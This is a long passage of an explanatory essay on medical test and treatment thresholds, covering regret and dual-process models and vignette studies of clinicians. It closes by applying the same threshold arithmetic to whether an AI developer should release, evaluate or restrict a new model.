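Most of the error for pneumonia came from the starting probability, but for heart disease practitioners also read far too much into the test. A positive exercise test should multiply the odds of disease by 2 to 2.7, but the median practitioner multiplied them by 21. Morgan and colleagues also asked about an imaginary disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer for the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%, while the correct answer is 2%.

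Differing definitions may explain some of the gap. The patient with the supposed urinary infection had foul-smelling urine but no pain, and the evidence range is based on the view that bacteria without symptoms are harmless. A practitioner who answered 80% after a positive culture may have meant, correctly, that bacteria were present. This explanation is less plausible for the pneumonia and breast cancer questions. Family physicians in Istanbul also overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios of *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*.

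These errors can make a threshold look much lower than it is. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of Morgan's practitioners would still give antibiotics. The median practitioner thought the probability of pneumonia was 50%, and treating at 50% shows only that they considered missing pneumonia at least as bad as giving needless antibiotics. The actual probability was at most 19%. An observer who assumed the practitioners knew this would conclude that they were willing to treat at 19%, and so considered missing pneumonia at least four times as bad.

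De Alencastro and colleagues draw a different lesson from similar errors. Only 29% of their doctors' estimates for appendicitis and 39% of those for sore throat fell in the right range, but the doctors' decisions mostly agreed with guidelines. The researchers suggest that numbers may not matter much in clinical decisions. For appendicitis, however, most of the doctors estimated a lower probability than the vignette assumed, and since the assumed figures came from hospitals, the doctors may have been closer to the truth about their own patients.

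### Different values and inconsistency

The mononucleosis study told clinicians the probability of disease, so they didn't have to estimate it. The testing threshold was 10.5% for those with more than ten years in practice and 7.3% for the rest. That difference must come from how they weighed the test's benefits and drawbacks, or from what they believed about its accuracy. Fewer than a third of the clinicians were in the less experienced group, so Cai, Ebell and Russo present the result as a hypothesis for a larger study.

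Djulbegovic, Ende and colleagues (2015), in *When is rational to order a diagnostic test, or prescribe treatment*, conclude from a review of the literature that differing thresholds can explain much of the variation in medical practice. Some of that variation reflects differences between patients rather than doctors. In a South African vignette study, described in the tuberculosis review, the treatment threshold for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis was 3.4% if they were unstable and 79.6% if they were stable. Taken literally, these thresholds mean that doctors considered untreated tuberculosis 28 times as bad as needless treatment in unstable patients, but only a quarter as bad in stable ones. The likely reason is that a stable patient can wait for more results, and withholding treatment today does little harm when the doctor can still start it next week.

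A doctor may also decide differently about the same patient on different days. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies of random variation in medical decisions, both between doctors and within one doctor, and finds the second kind in three of them. In one of the three, surgeons judged the same 19 cases twice. At least a fifth of the answers changed in 12 of the cases, and more than 40% changed in one. If every surgeon were equally inconsistent on a case, a reversal rate of 25% would mean that each gave their less usual answer about one time in seven.

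Clinicians in the remote-consultation study may also have been inconsistent, since they changed 31% of their decisions even when new information left the patient's probability in the same zone. But an individual clinician's thresholds can differ from the group's, and the first decision rested on the clinician's own estimate, so the changes don't prove inconsistency. To measure all three sources of variation, researchers could state the probability in every vignette and repeat some vignettes a few weeks later. Changed answers would show inconsistency, and stable differences between doctors would reflect values or beliefs about the test.

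### The cost ratio behind a pair of thresholds

When no test is available, the treatment threshold gives the ratio of B to H directly. With a test, both thresholds also depend on T, but two thresholds are enough to find both B/H and T/H if the test's accuracy is known. Let t be the testing threshold and a the test-treatment threshold. Each of Pauker and Kassirer's conditions can be solved for T:

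T = t × Se × B − (1 − t) × (1 − Sp) × H

T = (1 − a) × Sp × H − a × (1 − Se) × B

Setting the right-hand sides equal and collecting the terms in B and H gives:

B/H = [1 − t(1 − Sp) − a·Sp] / [t·Se + a(1 − Se)]

The thresholds of 3.0% and 44.1% in the shared example yield B/H = 9, the ratio used to calculate them. Substituting this ratio into the first equation gives T as a fraction of H.

Cai and colleagues' remote-consultation study uses a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% for the rapid influenza test, taken from a systematic review. For the American pair, the numerator is 1 − 0.002 − 0.523 = 0.475 and the denominator is 0.032 + 0.165 = 0.197.

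| Clinicians | B/H | Treatment threshold without a test | T as a share of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2.4 | 29% | 3% |
| Swiss | 0.8 | 56% | 14% |

The American doctors behaved as if leaving influenza untreated were 2.4 times as bad as treating a patient who didn't have it. The Swiss doctors behaved as if needless treatment were slightly worse than leaving influenza untreated.

A positive rapid test raises an American patient's probability of disease from 4.5% to 40%. If this is the last test, treatment is then worthwhile, because the threshold is 29%. Testing at 4.5% can therefore be useful even though a positive result leaves the patient below the test-treatment threshold of 55%, which applies only while the doctor can still test.

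Both ratios are believable for an antiviral drug that shortens influenza by about a day. In UCSF's textbook example, needless treatment costs $60, the price of the drug, and the ratio is 1.7, between the American and Swiss figures. At that price, the American ratio implies that the shorter illness is worth about $205 and the Swiss ratio implies about $107, compared with $160 in the textbook, and a doctor could defend any of these values.

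The implied cost of the test is harder to accept. It is about $8.60 for the Swiss, close to the textbook's $10, but only $1.70 for the Americans. The Americans may ignore a cost that the patient's insurer pays, or value the result for reasons other than prescribing. They may also have had a better test in mind. Assuming a sensitivity of 90% raises their implied test cost to $9, but it also doubles their ratio to 5.0 and raises the implied value of a shorter illness to about $360. The Swiss ratio rises only from 0.8 to 0.95.

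The American ratio is so sensitive to the assumed miss rate because the testing threshold is low, which makes a(1 − Se), the part that comes from missed cases, most of the denominator. For acute coronary syndrome, the Swiss pair gives a ratio of 60 if the tests are perfect and 12 if they miss one case in twenty, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the value Swiss doctors place on treating a heart attack.

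Comparing the two American influenza studies raises a further doubt. The testing threshold was about 5% in the office and 24% in remote consultations. Cai and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater burden of finding out more, because remote patients had to come in, while office patients only needed a swab. But a larger T should also lower the test-treatment threshold. With the ratio held at 2.4 and the same accuracy, a burden large enough to raise the testing threshold to 24% would lower the test-treatment threshold to 35%, or to 43% if the office visit never led to a wrong diagnosis. The observed test-treatment threshold in remote consultations was 63%.

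Something besides T must have changed, most likely H. A doctor may think it worse to prescribe needlessly for a patient she hasn't examined, especially if the patient has another illness that an examination would have found. If the visit is as accurate as the rapid test, the remote pair gives a ratio of 1.1, so H would have to be about 2.2 times as large as in the office. The influenza ratios are thus plausible in the settings where researchers obtained them, but a hospital that used the ratio from one setting to choose thresholds for the other would get them wrong.

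## Regret and dual-process models of the threshold

Clinicians may depart from the calculated thresholds because they misjudge probabilities or outcomes, or because they are not trying to maximize expected value. Some researchers think clinicians instead try to avoid regret or mix intuition with calculation, and have derived new thresholds on that basis.

### Regret theory

Regret theory began as an explanation of why people choosing between gambles don't always act as if they were maximizing the expected utility of their money. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) suggested that they also care about regret, the sense of loss they feel on learning that another option would have turned out better. Someone who gives up a little expected money to avoid that feeling can look irrational if only money is counted. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory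 in the same year. Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024), in *Decision threshold models in medical decision making*, credit Alvan Feinstein with bringing the idea into medicine in 1985, under the name "chagrin factor".

Regret is different from disappointment. A doctor who treats a sick patient and sees the treatment fail is disappointed, but has nothing to regret if the patient would have done no better without it. In *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, Bell responds to Anand's criticism that measurements of regret might also pick up disappointment.

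### Why regret can leave the threshold unchanged

The medical version defines regret as the value of the action that would have been best in hindsight, minus the value of the action taken. A doctor who sends a sick patient home has a regret of B, and one who treats a healthy patient has a regret of H. Correct decisions bring none. So:

Expected regret of not treating = pB

Expected regret of treating = (1 − p)H

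Treating has the lower expected regret when pB > (1 − p)H, which gives the ordinary treatment threshold, H/(H + B). Regret is the value of the best action in hindsight minus the value of the action taken. The doctor's choice doesn't affect the value of the best action in hindsight, so the option with the highest expected value always has the lowest expected regret. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) applies the same reasoning to prediction models and arrives at the formula for net benefit that Vickers and Elkin had derived from expected utility.

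Regret makes a difference only if it grows out of proportion to the loss. If regret is the loss raised to some power k, the threshold odds are (H/B) raised to the power k. With B = 9 and H = 1:

| Regret grows with | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The square root of the loss | 25% |
| The loss itself | 10% |
| The square of the loss | 1.2% |
| The cube of the loss | 0.14% |

With squared regret, one missed case weighs as much as 81 needless treatments. A doctor who weighs regret this way would treat all of 1,000 patients who each have a 2% probability of disease. Treatment would help the 20 sick patients, a gain of 180 units, and harm the 980 healthy ones, a loss of 980 units. If the unit is a month of healthy life, each patient would lose about 24 days on average so that the doctor could avoid a few large regrets. If H is larger than B, squaring raises the threshold instead.

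Regret of this kind can also make choices go in circles. Take three drugs and a disease with three equally likely variants:

| Healthy months gained | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drug B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Drug C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every drug gains two months on average. A doctor who chooses A over B risks a regret of one month in two of the variants, while choosing B over A risks a regret of two months in one variant. When the regrets are squared, the single two-month regret outweighs the two one-month regrets, so she prefers A to B. By the same reasoning she prefers B to C, and C to A. Critics of regret theory say that someone with these preferences could be led to pay for one swap after another until her money ran out. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden reply with a version that covers choices from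 more than two options and in which this can't happen.

*Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983), also by Bell, considers people who never find out what the rejected option would have led to. Doctors are often in that position. A missed disease usually becomes apparent, but a healthy patient who is treated and stays well looks like a success. If a doctor regrets only the errors she learns about, and she learns of every missed case but only a quarter of the needless treatments, her threshold falls from 10% to 0.25/9.25, or 2.7%. A hospital could correct this by telling doctors which of the patients they treated turned out not to have the disease.

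### Measuring regret on two scales

To find a doctor's threshold, Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask two questions. How much would you regret failing to give a necessary treatment, from 0 to 100? How much would you regret giving an unnecessary one? A doctor who answers 60 and 30 regards the first error as twice as bad, so her threshold is 30/90, or 33%. (The paper says that a doctor with no regret about needless treatment has a threshold of 100%. Its formula gives 0%, which makes more sense, since such a doctor has no reason to hold back.)

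The method is quick, and it lets a doctor weigh all the consequences together instead of scoring each one. But when the score on the second scale is low, a small change in it can move the threshold a lot. If a doctor gives a missed cancer 100, raising the score for an unnecessary biopsy from 5 to 10 raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%, and few people can tell a regret of 5 from a regret of 10. The scores also measure feelings. If those grow out of proportion to losses, the scales will give the threshold that minimizes the doctor's regret, which may not be best for the patient.

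### Acceptable regret

The same paper defines acceptable regret as the loss a decision-maker is willing to bear if a decision proves wrong. One hypothetical doctor would tolerate missing one cancer in every 20. He is therefore comfortable withholding a biopsy when the probability of cancer is below 5%, because the expected regret is less than 5% of B. Another would tolerate 40 unnecessary biopsies among 80 healthy men, and is comfortable doing a biopsy when the probability is above 50%.

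These limits can leave a gap in which neither choice is acceptable. Suppose that in the shared example a doctor can accept an expected regret of 0.45 units. Withholding treatment is acceptable when 9p is at most 0.45, so up to a probability of 5%. Treating is acceptable when 1 − p is at most 0.45, so from 55% upward. The gap closes only if she can accept 0.9 units, the expected regret of either choice at the 10% threshold.

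A doctor with such a gap will overtest. Under Pauker and Kassirer's formulas, a patient with a 50% probability of disease should be treated immediately. This doctor finds the expected regret of treating, 0.5, slightly too high, and orders the test. A positive result raises the probability to 82%, and she treats comfortably. A negative result lowers it to 11%, where the expected regret is 0.89 for treating and 1.0 for not treating. She is then further from a comfortable decision than before the test, and will want to test again.

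Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, argue that acceptable regret explains why a "stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty" may not be irrational. They cite research in which patients would accept a possibly wrong hospice referral only if their probability of dying within six months was above 96%. This may be why patients typically enter a hospice less than a week before they die. But the ordinary formula also gives a threshold of 96% if patients think that giving up too early is 24 times as bad as going on too long, so the high threshold alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

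### Combining intuition and calculation

Dual-process theory, which many psychologists accept, divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, analytical kind. Djulbegovic, Hozo, Pauker and colleagues (2012) used it in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* to build a new treatment threshold. They adapted Mukherjee's model, in which the value of an option is a weighted average of its intuitive value and its analytical value. The weight on the intuitive value is γ (gamma), between 0 and 1.

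The analytical part is the ordinary expected value. The intuitive part registers that the patient may be sick or may be healthy but ignores how likely each is, so it gives both a weight of one-half. It judges errors by regret, written here as Bi for failing to treat a sick patient and Hi for treating a healthy one. Treating is then better when

(1 − γ) × (pB − (1 − p)H) + γ × (Bi − Hi)/2 > 0

Solving for p gives the paper's formula:

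Threshold = H/(B + H) × (1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (Hi/H) × (1 − Bi/Hi))

If γ is 0, this is the ordinary threshold. Otherwise, it is lower than the ordinary threshold when Bi is larger than Hi and higher when Bi is smaller.

The paper's main example is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. On the least favorable estimates, anticoagulant drugs save 17.5 lives per hundred patients with a clot and cause 5 deaths from bleeding per hundred patients without one, so the ordinary threshold for treatment is a 22% probability of a clot. Most experts recommend treatment only above 95%. The formula can produce a similarly high threshold, 97%, for a doctor who has recently seen a patient bleed badly, feels that the harm of treatment exceeds the benefit by 10 deaths per hundred, and gives intuition a weight of 0.77.

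That match is weak evidence for the model, because the 10 deaths and the 0.77 were chosen to produce it. With a weight of 0.70 the threshold would be 74%, and with 0.78 it would be above 100%, so she would never treat without certainty. The paper describes the formula as a rough, partly qualitative account. In its second example, a transplant for leukemia improves survival by 12 percentage points and raises deaths from treatment by 16 points, so the ordinary threshold is a 57% risk of relapse. A doctor who has just lost a transplant patient and feels the danger is twice as great will never recommend the procedure if the weight on intuition is above 0.55.

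The formula can change the threshold even when feelings and evidence agree. Suppose Bi is 9 and Hi is 1, the same as B and H. A weight of 0.1 on intuition lowers the threshold from 10% to 5.6%, and a weight of 0.2 lowers it to zero, so the doctor treats everyone. The change comes entirely from the assumption that, in intuitive judgement, every possible disease has a 50% chance of being present.

Another problem is that the formula adds regret to evidence, so Hi has to be in the same unit as H. Nobody knows how many deaths per hundred patients correspond to a score of 30 on a regret scale, and doubling the conversion rate doubles the shift in the threshold.

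### Adding a test to the dual-process model

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, added testing to the model. Intuitive judgment ignores probabilities, so it doesn't account for a test making the right decision more likely. The intuitive value of testing is the average of the values of treating and not treating, minus the felt harm of the test, Ti. An average can't be higher than the better of the two, so a purely intuitive doctor (γ = 1) never tests. She treats if Bi is larger than Hi and otherwise doesn't treat.

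For other doctors, the two thresholds are:

Testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + T + w × ((Hi − Bi)/4 + Ti)) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

Test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − T − w × ((Bi − Hi)/4 + Ti)) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

Here w is γ/(1 − γ). These are Pauker and Kassirer's formulas with one more term in each numerator. In the shared example, with feelings that match the evidence, they give:

| Weight on intuition | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
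|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 44.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 14% |
| 0.3 | Treat everyone without testing | |

The paper contains two errors about the testing threshold. It prints the condition Hi + 4Ti > Bi both for when intuition raises the threshold and for when intuition lowers it. The second should be Hi + 4Ti < Bi, which follows from the formula above. The paper is also wrong that the threshold approaches 100% as the test's specificity approaches 100%. Under its own valuations, the ordinary testing threshold at perfect specificity is T/(Se × B), as in Pauker and Kassirer's model, or 0.6% in the shared example. The mistake probably arose because the paper's version of the formula divides by 1 − Sp, which looks like division by zero until the terms cancel.

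A third error matters more for practice. The paper says that doctors needn't worry about false positives, because a test's accuracy doesn't affect the thresholds. Accuracy doesn't affect whether intuition raises or lowers the thresholds, but both formulas contain Se and Sp, so both thresholds change when the test gets worse.

The paper argues that expected utility gives absurd advice on prostate cancer. By its calculation, if surgery saves 10 lives per hundred men with cancer and kills 0.4 per hundred, a doctor should do a biopsy at any probability of cancer above 0% and operate without a biopsy above 21%. Those thresholds leave out the 0.09% risk of death from the biopsy, and including it changes them to 1.3% and 16%. The paper then replaces surgical deaths with the 37% risk of erectile dysfunction, which treats that harm as equal to death, and reports an upper threshold of 49%. The correct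 figure on those assumptions is 96%.

Expected utility can count both harms at once. If erectile dysfunction is a tenth as bad as death, H is 0.4 + 3.7 = 4.1, and the thresholds are 3.8% and 72%. The one-tenth is hard to choose, and the dual-process model avoids that choice only by requiring a single score that covers everything.

### An experiment with 41 participants

*How do physicians decide to treat* (2014) compared the three models with actual choices. The participants, all but two of them practicing physicians, read three vignettes about pulmonary embolism and three about leukemia that might relapse. They also rated their regret on the two scales for each vignette. The three vignettes for each disease had a low ratio of benefit to harm (and so a high threshold), a medium ratio and a high ratio. Every embolism vignette gave a 50% probability of disease.

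The researchers calculated each participant's threshold under each model, and counted how often the model's prediction matched the decision to treat or not.

| Vignette | Chose treatment | Expected utility matches | Regret matches | Dual-process matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, medium threshold | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, high threshold | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Embolism, low threshold | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
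| Leukemia, medium threshold | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukemia, high threshold | 8 | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| Leukemia, low threshold | 36 | 36 | 23 | 33 |
| Total of 246 | 168 | 168 | 187 | 208 |

Fewer physicians treated when the threshold was higher, as any threshold model predicts. The odds of a match were 2.61 times as high for the dual-process model as for expected utility (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08), and 1.75 times as high as for regret (1.11 to 2.77). The counts show that the abstract swaps these two ratios. The odds were 1.49 times as high for regret as for expected utility, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

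The expected-utility column is identical to the number who chose treatment, so that model predicted treatment for everyone in every vignette and could not match a physician who declined. The other two models used each participant's own regret scores, so their predictions could differ from person to person. With a 50% probability of embolism, the regret model predicts treatment whenever a physician scores the regret of failing to treat at least as high as the regret of treating needlessly, so asking for the scores is close to asking whether the physician would treat.

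Using a person's own scores doesn't guarantee a better fit. In the four vignettes with a medium or low threshold, expected utility matched 144 of 164 decisions, the dual-process model 138 and regret 131. The other two models' advantage came entirely from the two high-threshold vignettes, where expected utility matched 24 of 82. A simple rule that predicts treatment in every vignette except those two would have matched 202 of the 246 decisions, six fewer than the dual-process model. Such a rule is easy to find once the decisions are known, but it shows how little the individual scores added.

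The experiment also did not measure the weight on intuition, γ, separately. The researchers calculated it as the gap between the regret threshold and the expected-utility threshold, divided by the expected-utility threshold and capped at 1. A doctor with an expected-utility threshold of 10% and a regret threshold of 25% therefore gets a γ of 1. Because she regrets failing to treat more than treating needlessly, the model predicts that she will treat everyone, even though both her thresholds are at least 10%. A fairer test would use regret scores from one vignette to predict decisions in another, and would let the expected-utility threshold vary with each physician's estimates of B and H.

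### How much research there is

Scarffe and colleagues reviewed 95 articles on medical thresholds that went beyond expected utility. Of these, 68 named a theory or method, most often regret (24). Another 18 used regression to estimate thresholds from past decisions, as the vignette studies do, though the reviewers doubt that this is a distinct theory. Only six used dual-process theory. Two were theoretical, three were reviews, and one was the experiment with 41 participants, so the claim that the dual-process model describes doctors best rests on a single small study. The review excluded articles that used only expected utility, so its counts don't show how popular regret is compared with expected utility.

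Forty-four of the articles discussed personal or practical influences on thresholds, such as age, specialty, previous experience of the disease and time pressure. The findings on many of these influences were inconsistent. Years in practice, for example, made a significant difference in five studies but not in two others.

### Whether regret should guide decisions

Bell hoped that adding regret would make expected utility a better guide to decisions as well as a better description of them. Djulbegovic and colleagues go further in their 2017 paper by defending what they call normative pluralism, the view that different theories of rationality suit different clinical situations. Their main example is the 2.7% threshold for tuberculosis in Rwanda, which comes from a benefit about 36 times as large as the harm. They write that treating at that threshold, when most of the patients treated don't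 have the disease, "can hardly be considered a rational course of action". When researchers took regret into account, the threshold was between 20% and 60%.

The higher threshold leaves many sick people untreated. Among 1,000 patients with a 15% probability of tuberculosis, withholding treatment spares 850 healthy people one unit of harm each, but deprives 150 sick people of 36 units of benefit each, or 5,400 in all. If the objection to treating at 2.7% is the waste of drugs and staff time, that cost belongs in H. To justify a threshold of 20%, it would have to make H nine times as large as the medical harm alone. A health ministry can check whether that is plausible, which it can't do for the size of a doctor's regret.

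The 2014 paper offers a different argument for looking beyond expected utility. It told participants the threshold that expected utility recommended, and 71% of them knew the principles of decision analysis, yet many still declined to treat. The paper concludes that physicians reject expected utility as a standard rather than simply miscalculating. But a physician who declined may have accepted the standard and doubted the figures, for example because the vignette left out a side effect that worried her.

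Normative pluralism also needs a rule for matching theories to situations. Without one, almost any decision is rational under some theory, so nobody could identify a case of overtreatment or undertreatment, the problems the 2017 paper set out to explain.

A patient's regret is easier to defend as a reason to move the threshold. If he would be tormented by having declined a biopsy that would have found his cancer, that suffering is one of the consequences of the decision. Adding three units for it in the shared example raises B from 9 to 12 and lowers the threshold from 10% to 7.7%, with no change to the formula. A doctor's regret about earlier patients is a much weaker reason. The 2017 paper describes a study by Hemmerich and colleagues of physicians who had lost a patient while watching a small aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) instead of operating. These physicians operated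 sooner on their next patients, even against guidelines, although one death is very little evidence that the next patient's aneurysm is dangerous.

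## Restricting, evaluating or releasing an AI system

Pauker and Kassirer's formulas can compare restricting, evaluating and releasing an AI model once each of their terms is defined for AI models. The disease is the hardest term to translate. "The model is dangerous" is too vague to have a probability, because the same model can be harmless inside a company and harmful on the open internet. The equivalent of having the disease is therefore that the model would cause serious harm if the developer released it with its present safeguards.

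| Term | For a patient | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The patient has the disease | The model would cause serious harm on release with its present safeguards |
| Acting | Treating | Restricting |
| B | What treatment gains a sick patient | The harm that restriction avoids if the model is dangerous |
| H | What treatment costs a healthy patient | The benefit that users and the company lose if the model is harmless |
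| T | The burden of the test | Evaluators' time and computing power, and the delay |
| Se | Share of sick patients who test positive | Share of dangerous models that set off an alarm |
| Sp | Share of healthy patients who test negative | Share of harmless models that get a clean result |

Most of T is usually delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Part of the loss from delay is the benefit that users miss, and the rest is the company's lost lead, which is partly a rival's gain.

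Restriction also comes in degrees. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release. Each option has its own p, B and H, so a developer may have to make the comparison several times.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. The unit is the good that a harmless model would do in the year before a better one replaces it, so H = 1. A dangerous model would do 49 units of harm. An evaluation costs 0.1, or about five weeks of delay, and it catches 70% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. The thresholds are:

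Testing threshold = (0.1 × 1 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 49) = 0.2/34.4 = 0.6%

Test-treatment threshold = (0.9 × 1 − 0.1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 49) = 0.8/15.6 = 5.1%

The developer should release the model if p is below 0.6%, evaluate it between 0.6% and 5.1%, and restrict it above that. Without an available evaluation, the action threshold would be 1/50, or 2%. The gains in the table are relative to releasing the model immediately.

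| p | Gain from restricting | Gain from evaluating | p after a clean result | p after an alarm | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −0.90 | −0.13 | 0.07% | 1.4% | Release |
| 1% | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.3% | 6.6% | Evaluate |
| 2% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.7% | 12.5% | Evaluate |
| 5% | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.7% | 27% | Evaluate |
| 10% | 4.00 | 3.24 | 3.6% | 44% | Restrict |

At p = 2%, an alarm raises the probability to 12.5%. Seven out of eight models that set off the alarm would be harmless, but the developer should still restrict the model, because a dangerous release is 49 times as bad as a needless restriction. A clean result lowers the probability to 0.7%, which is still just inside the middle zone. A second evaluation would then be worth 0.03 if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the second evaluation would miss the same dangers as the first, the developer should release the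 model.

B is the most uncertain of these numbers. If it were 490, the thresholds would be 0.06% and 0.54%. If two people agreed on every other number and p were 0.56%, the one who put B at 49 would release the model without evaluating it, and the one who put B at 490 would restrict it without evaluating it.

### Provisional restriction

Withholding a new model until the evaluators report is like giving antibiotics while the laboratory grows a culture. If the evaluators find no problem, the restriction ends, and the release of a harmless model has been delayed by only five weeks.

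Whether to restrict a model during its evaluation depends on how fast the harm would come. If benefit and harm both build up steadily over the year, five weeks of a harmless model bring 0.1 of benefit and five weeks of a dangerous one do 4.9 of harm. The ratio is still 49 and the break-even probability 2%, so a model with a 1% probability of being dangerous should be on sale while the evaluators work. But a dangerous model might do all its damage in the first weeks, for example by helping one user make a weapon. Withholding the model then gives up 0.1 if it is harmless and avoids 49 if it is dangerous, and the break-even probability falls to 0.2%. That is below the testing threshold, so any model worth evaluating is also worth withholding until the result arrives.

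Early treatment can spoil a test. If a patient takes antibiotics before the doctor draws blood, the bacteria may not grow in the laboratory. Similarly, if nobody outside the company can use a model, the company gets no evidence about how outsiders would use it.

### Releasing to a few users and watching

A developer can instead give the model to a small group and watch what happens. If the group is a random tenth of users, it brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the danger, so the break-even probability is again 2%. If the developer chooses users who account for 10% of the benefit and 1% of the danger, the break-even probability rises to 17%.

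A trial with trusted users may reveal accidents and abilities that the evaluators missed. But these users are not the people most likely to misuse the model, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about what the public would do with it.

Releasing a model that can find software flaws to defenders first has a second advantage, because they can repair the flaws before attackers get the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both speed up and the attacker still tends to finish first. In the paper's calculations, moving everyone from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from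 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defenders' losses. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders 24 weeks before everyone else brought the frequency back to 0.27. An embargo gave defenders no head start, because both sides kept the older model.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the figure of 24 weeks. A panel of language models playing security experts estimated how often each step succeeds. The researchers also set the cost of delay within the range where a window of intermediate length is best, so the calculation can't show whether the real cost falls in that range. The model also leaves out attackers who get early access by breaking into a defender's account.

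### Danger in degrees

In the formulas a patient either has the disease or doesn't, but a model may be slightly or catastrophically dangerous. B can be an average over these degrees of danger. Suppose the 2% probability that the model is dangerous consists of a 1.9% chance of 10 units of harm and a 0.1% chance of 790 units. The average harm from a dangerous model is still 49, and the action threshold is still 2%.

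The evaluation may be worth less, though. If it catches 72% of models with milder dangers and 32% of those with severe ones, it catches 70% of dangerous models overall but prevents only 40% of the expected harm, and its net gain at p = 2% falls from 0.49 to 0.19. Sensitivity to the worst dangers therefore matters far out of proportion to their share of cases.

The extreme case is a danger to all of humanity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. With an infinite B, both thresholds would be zero and no developer could ever release anything. The paper proposes the British safety principle of making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers consider whether the next precaution is worth its cost rather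 than multiplying by infinity. But deciding what is reasonable still means putting some finite value on the catastrophe.

### Danger that depends on safeguards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train a model, which safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

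*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm a model adds through cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. The result is multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for vetted users, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. The inputs are the paper's own illustrative guesses, and the $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's harm.

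The threshold model can accommodate this if p is assigned to an AI model and its release plan together. A new safeguard then changes p, but it moves the thresholds only if it also affects B or H. Developers can therefore lower the risk before deciding on release, whereas doctors can rarely make a patient less likely to have the disease before deciding on treatment.

Suppose p is 5%. Compared with knowing for certain which models are dangerous, the average loss is 2.45 units for releasing, 0.95 for restricting and 0.93 for evaluating. A safeguard that would prevent the harm in four out of five dangerous cases lowers p to 1%. If the safeguard itself adds a loss of 0.2, including the legitimate requests it blocks, then the total loss from adding it and evaluating the model again is 0.55. A developer whose model is near the upper threshold should therefore look for a better safeguard before giving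 up on release.

### No base rate

Developers have hardly any record of past models from which to estimate p, and each new model differs from the last. A developer who restricts a model also never finds out whether it would have done harm.

Meta chooses comparable earlier models as a reference class. This should work for a small update but less well for a model with new capabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks, which break a probability into a chain of conditional ones. An expert who can't estimate how likely a disaster is may still be able to estimate reasonably well how often an intruder in a company's network can reach its backups.

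The decision may also need only a rough estimate. In the example, the middle zone's upper limit is nearly nine times its lower one, so assessors who estimated 1% and 4% would both choose to evaluate. If they estimated 0.1% and 10%, the model would lead them to different decisions.

A higher starting probability also calls for stronger evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much. Let L be the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Kaur's rule is to release the model if the odds of danger after the evaluation are no more than 1/L, which is the action threshold in the form of odds. The evaluation must therefore multiply the starting odds by no more than

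1 / (L × starting odds)

If L is 100 and the starting odds of danger are even, a clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold to justify release. In the example, L is 49 and a clean result cuts the odds threefold, because dangerous models pass 30% of the time and harmless ones 90%. That justifies release only if p was below about 5.8% before the test. Someone who starts at 50% needs a 49-fold cut, which takes evidence about 16 times as strong as this test provides.

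### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

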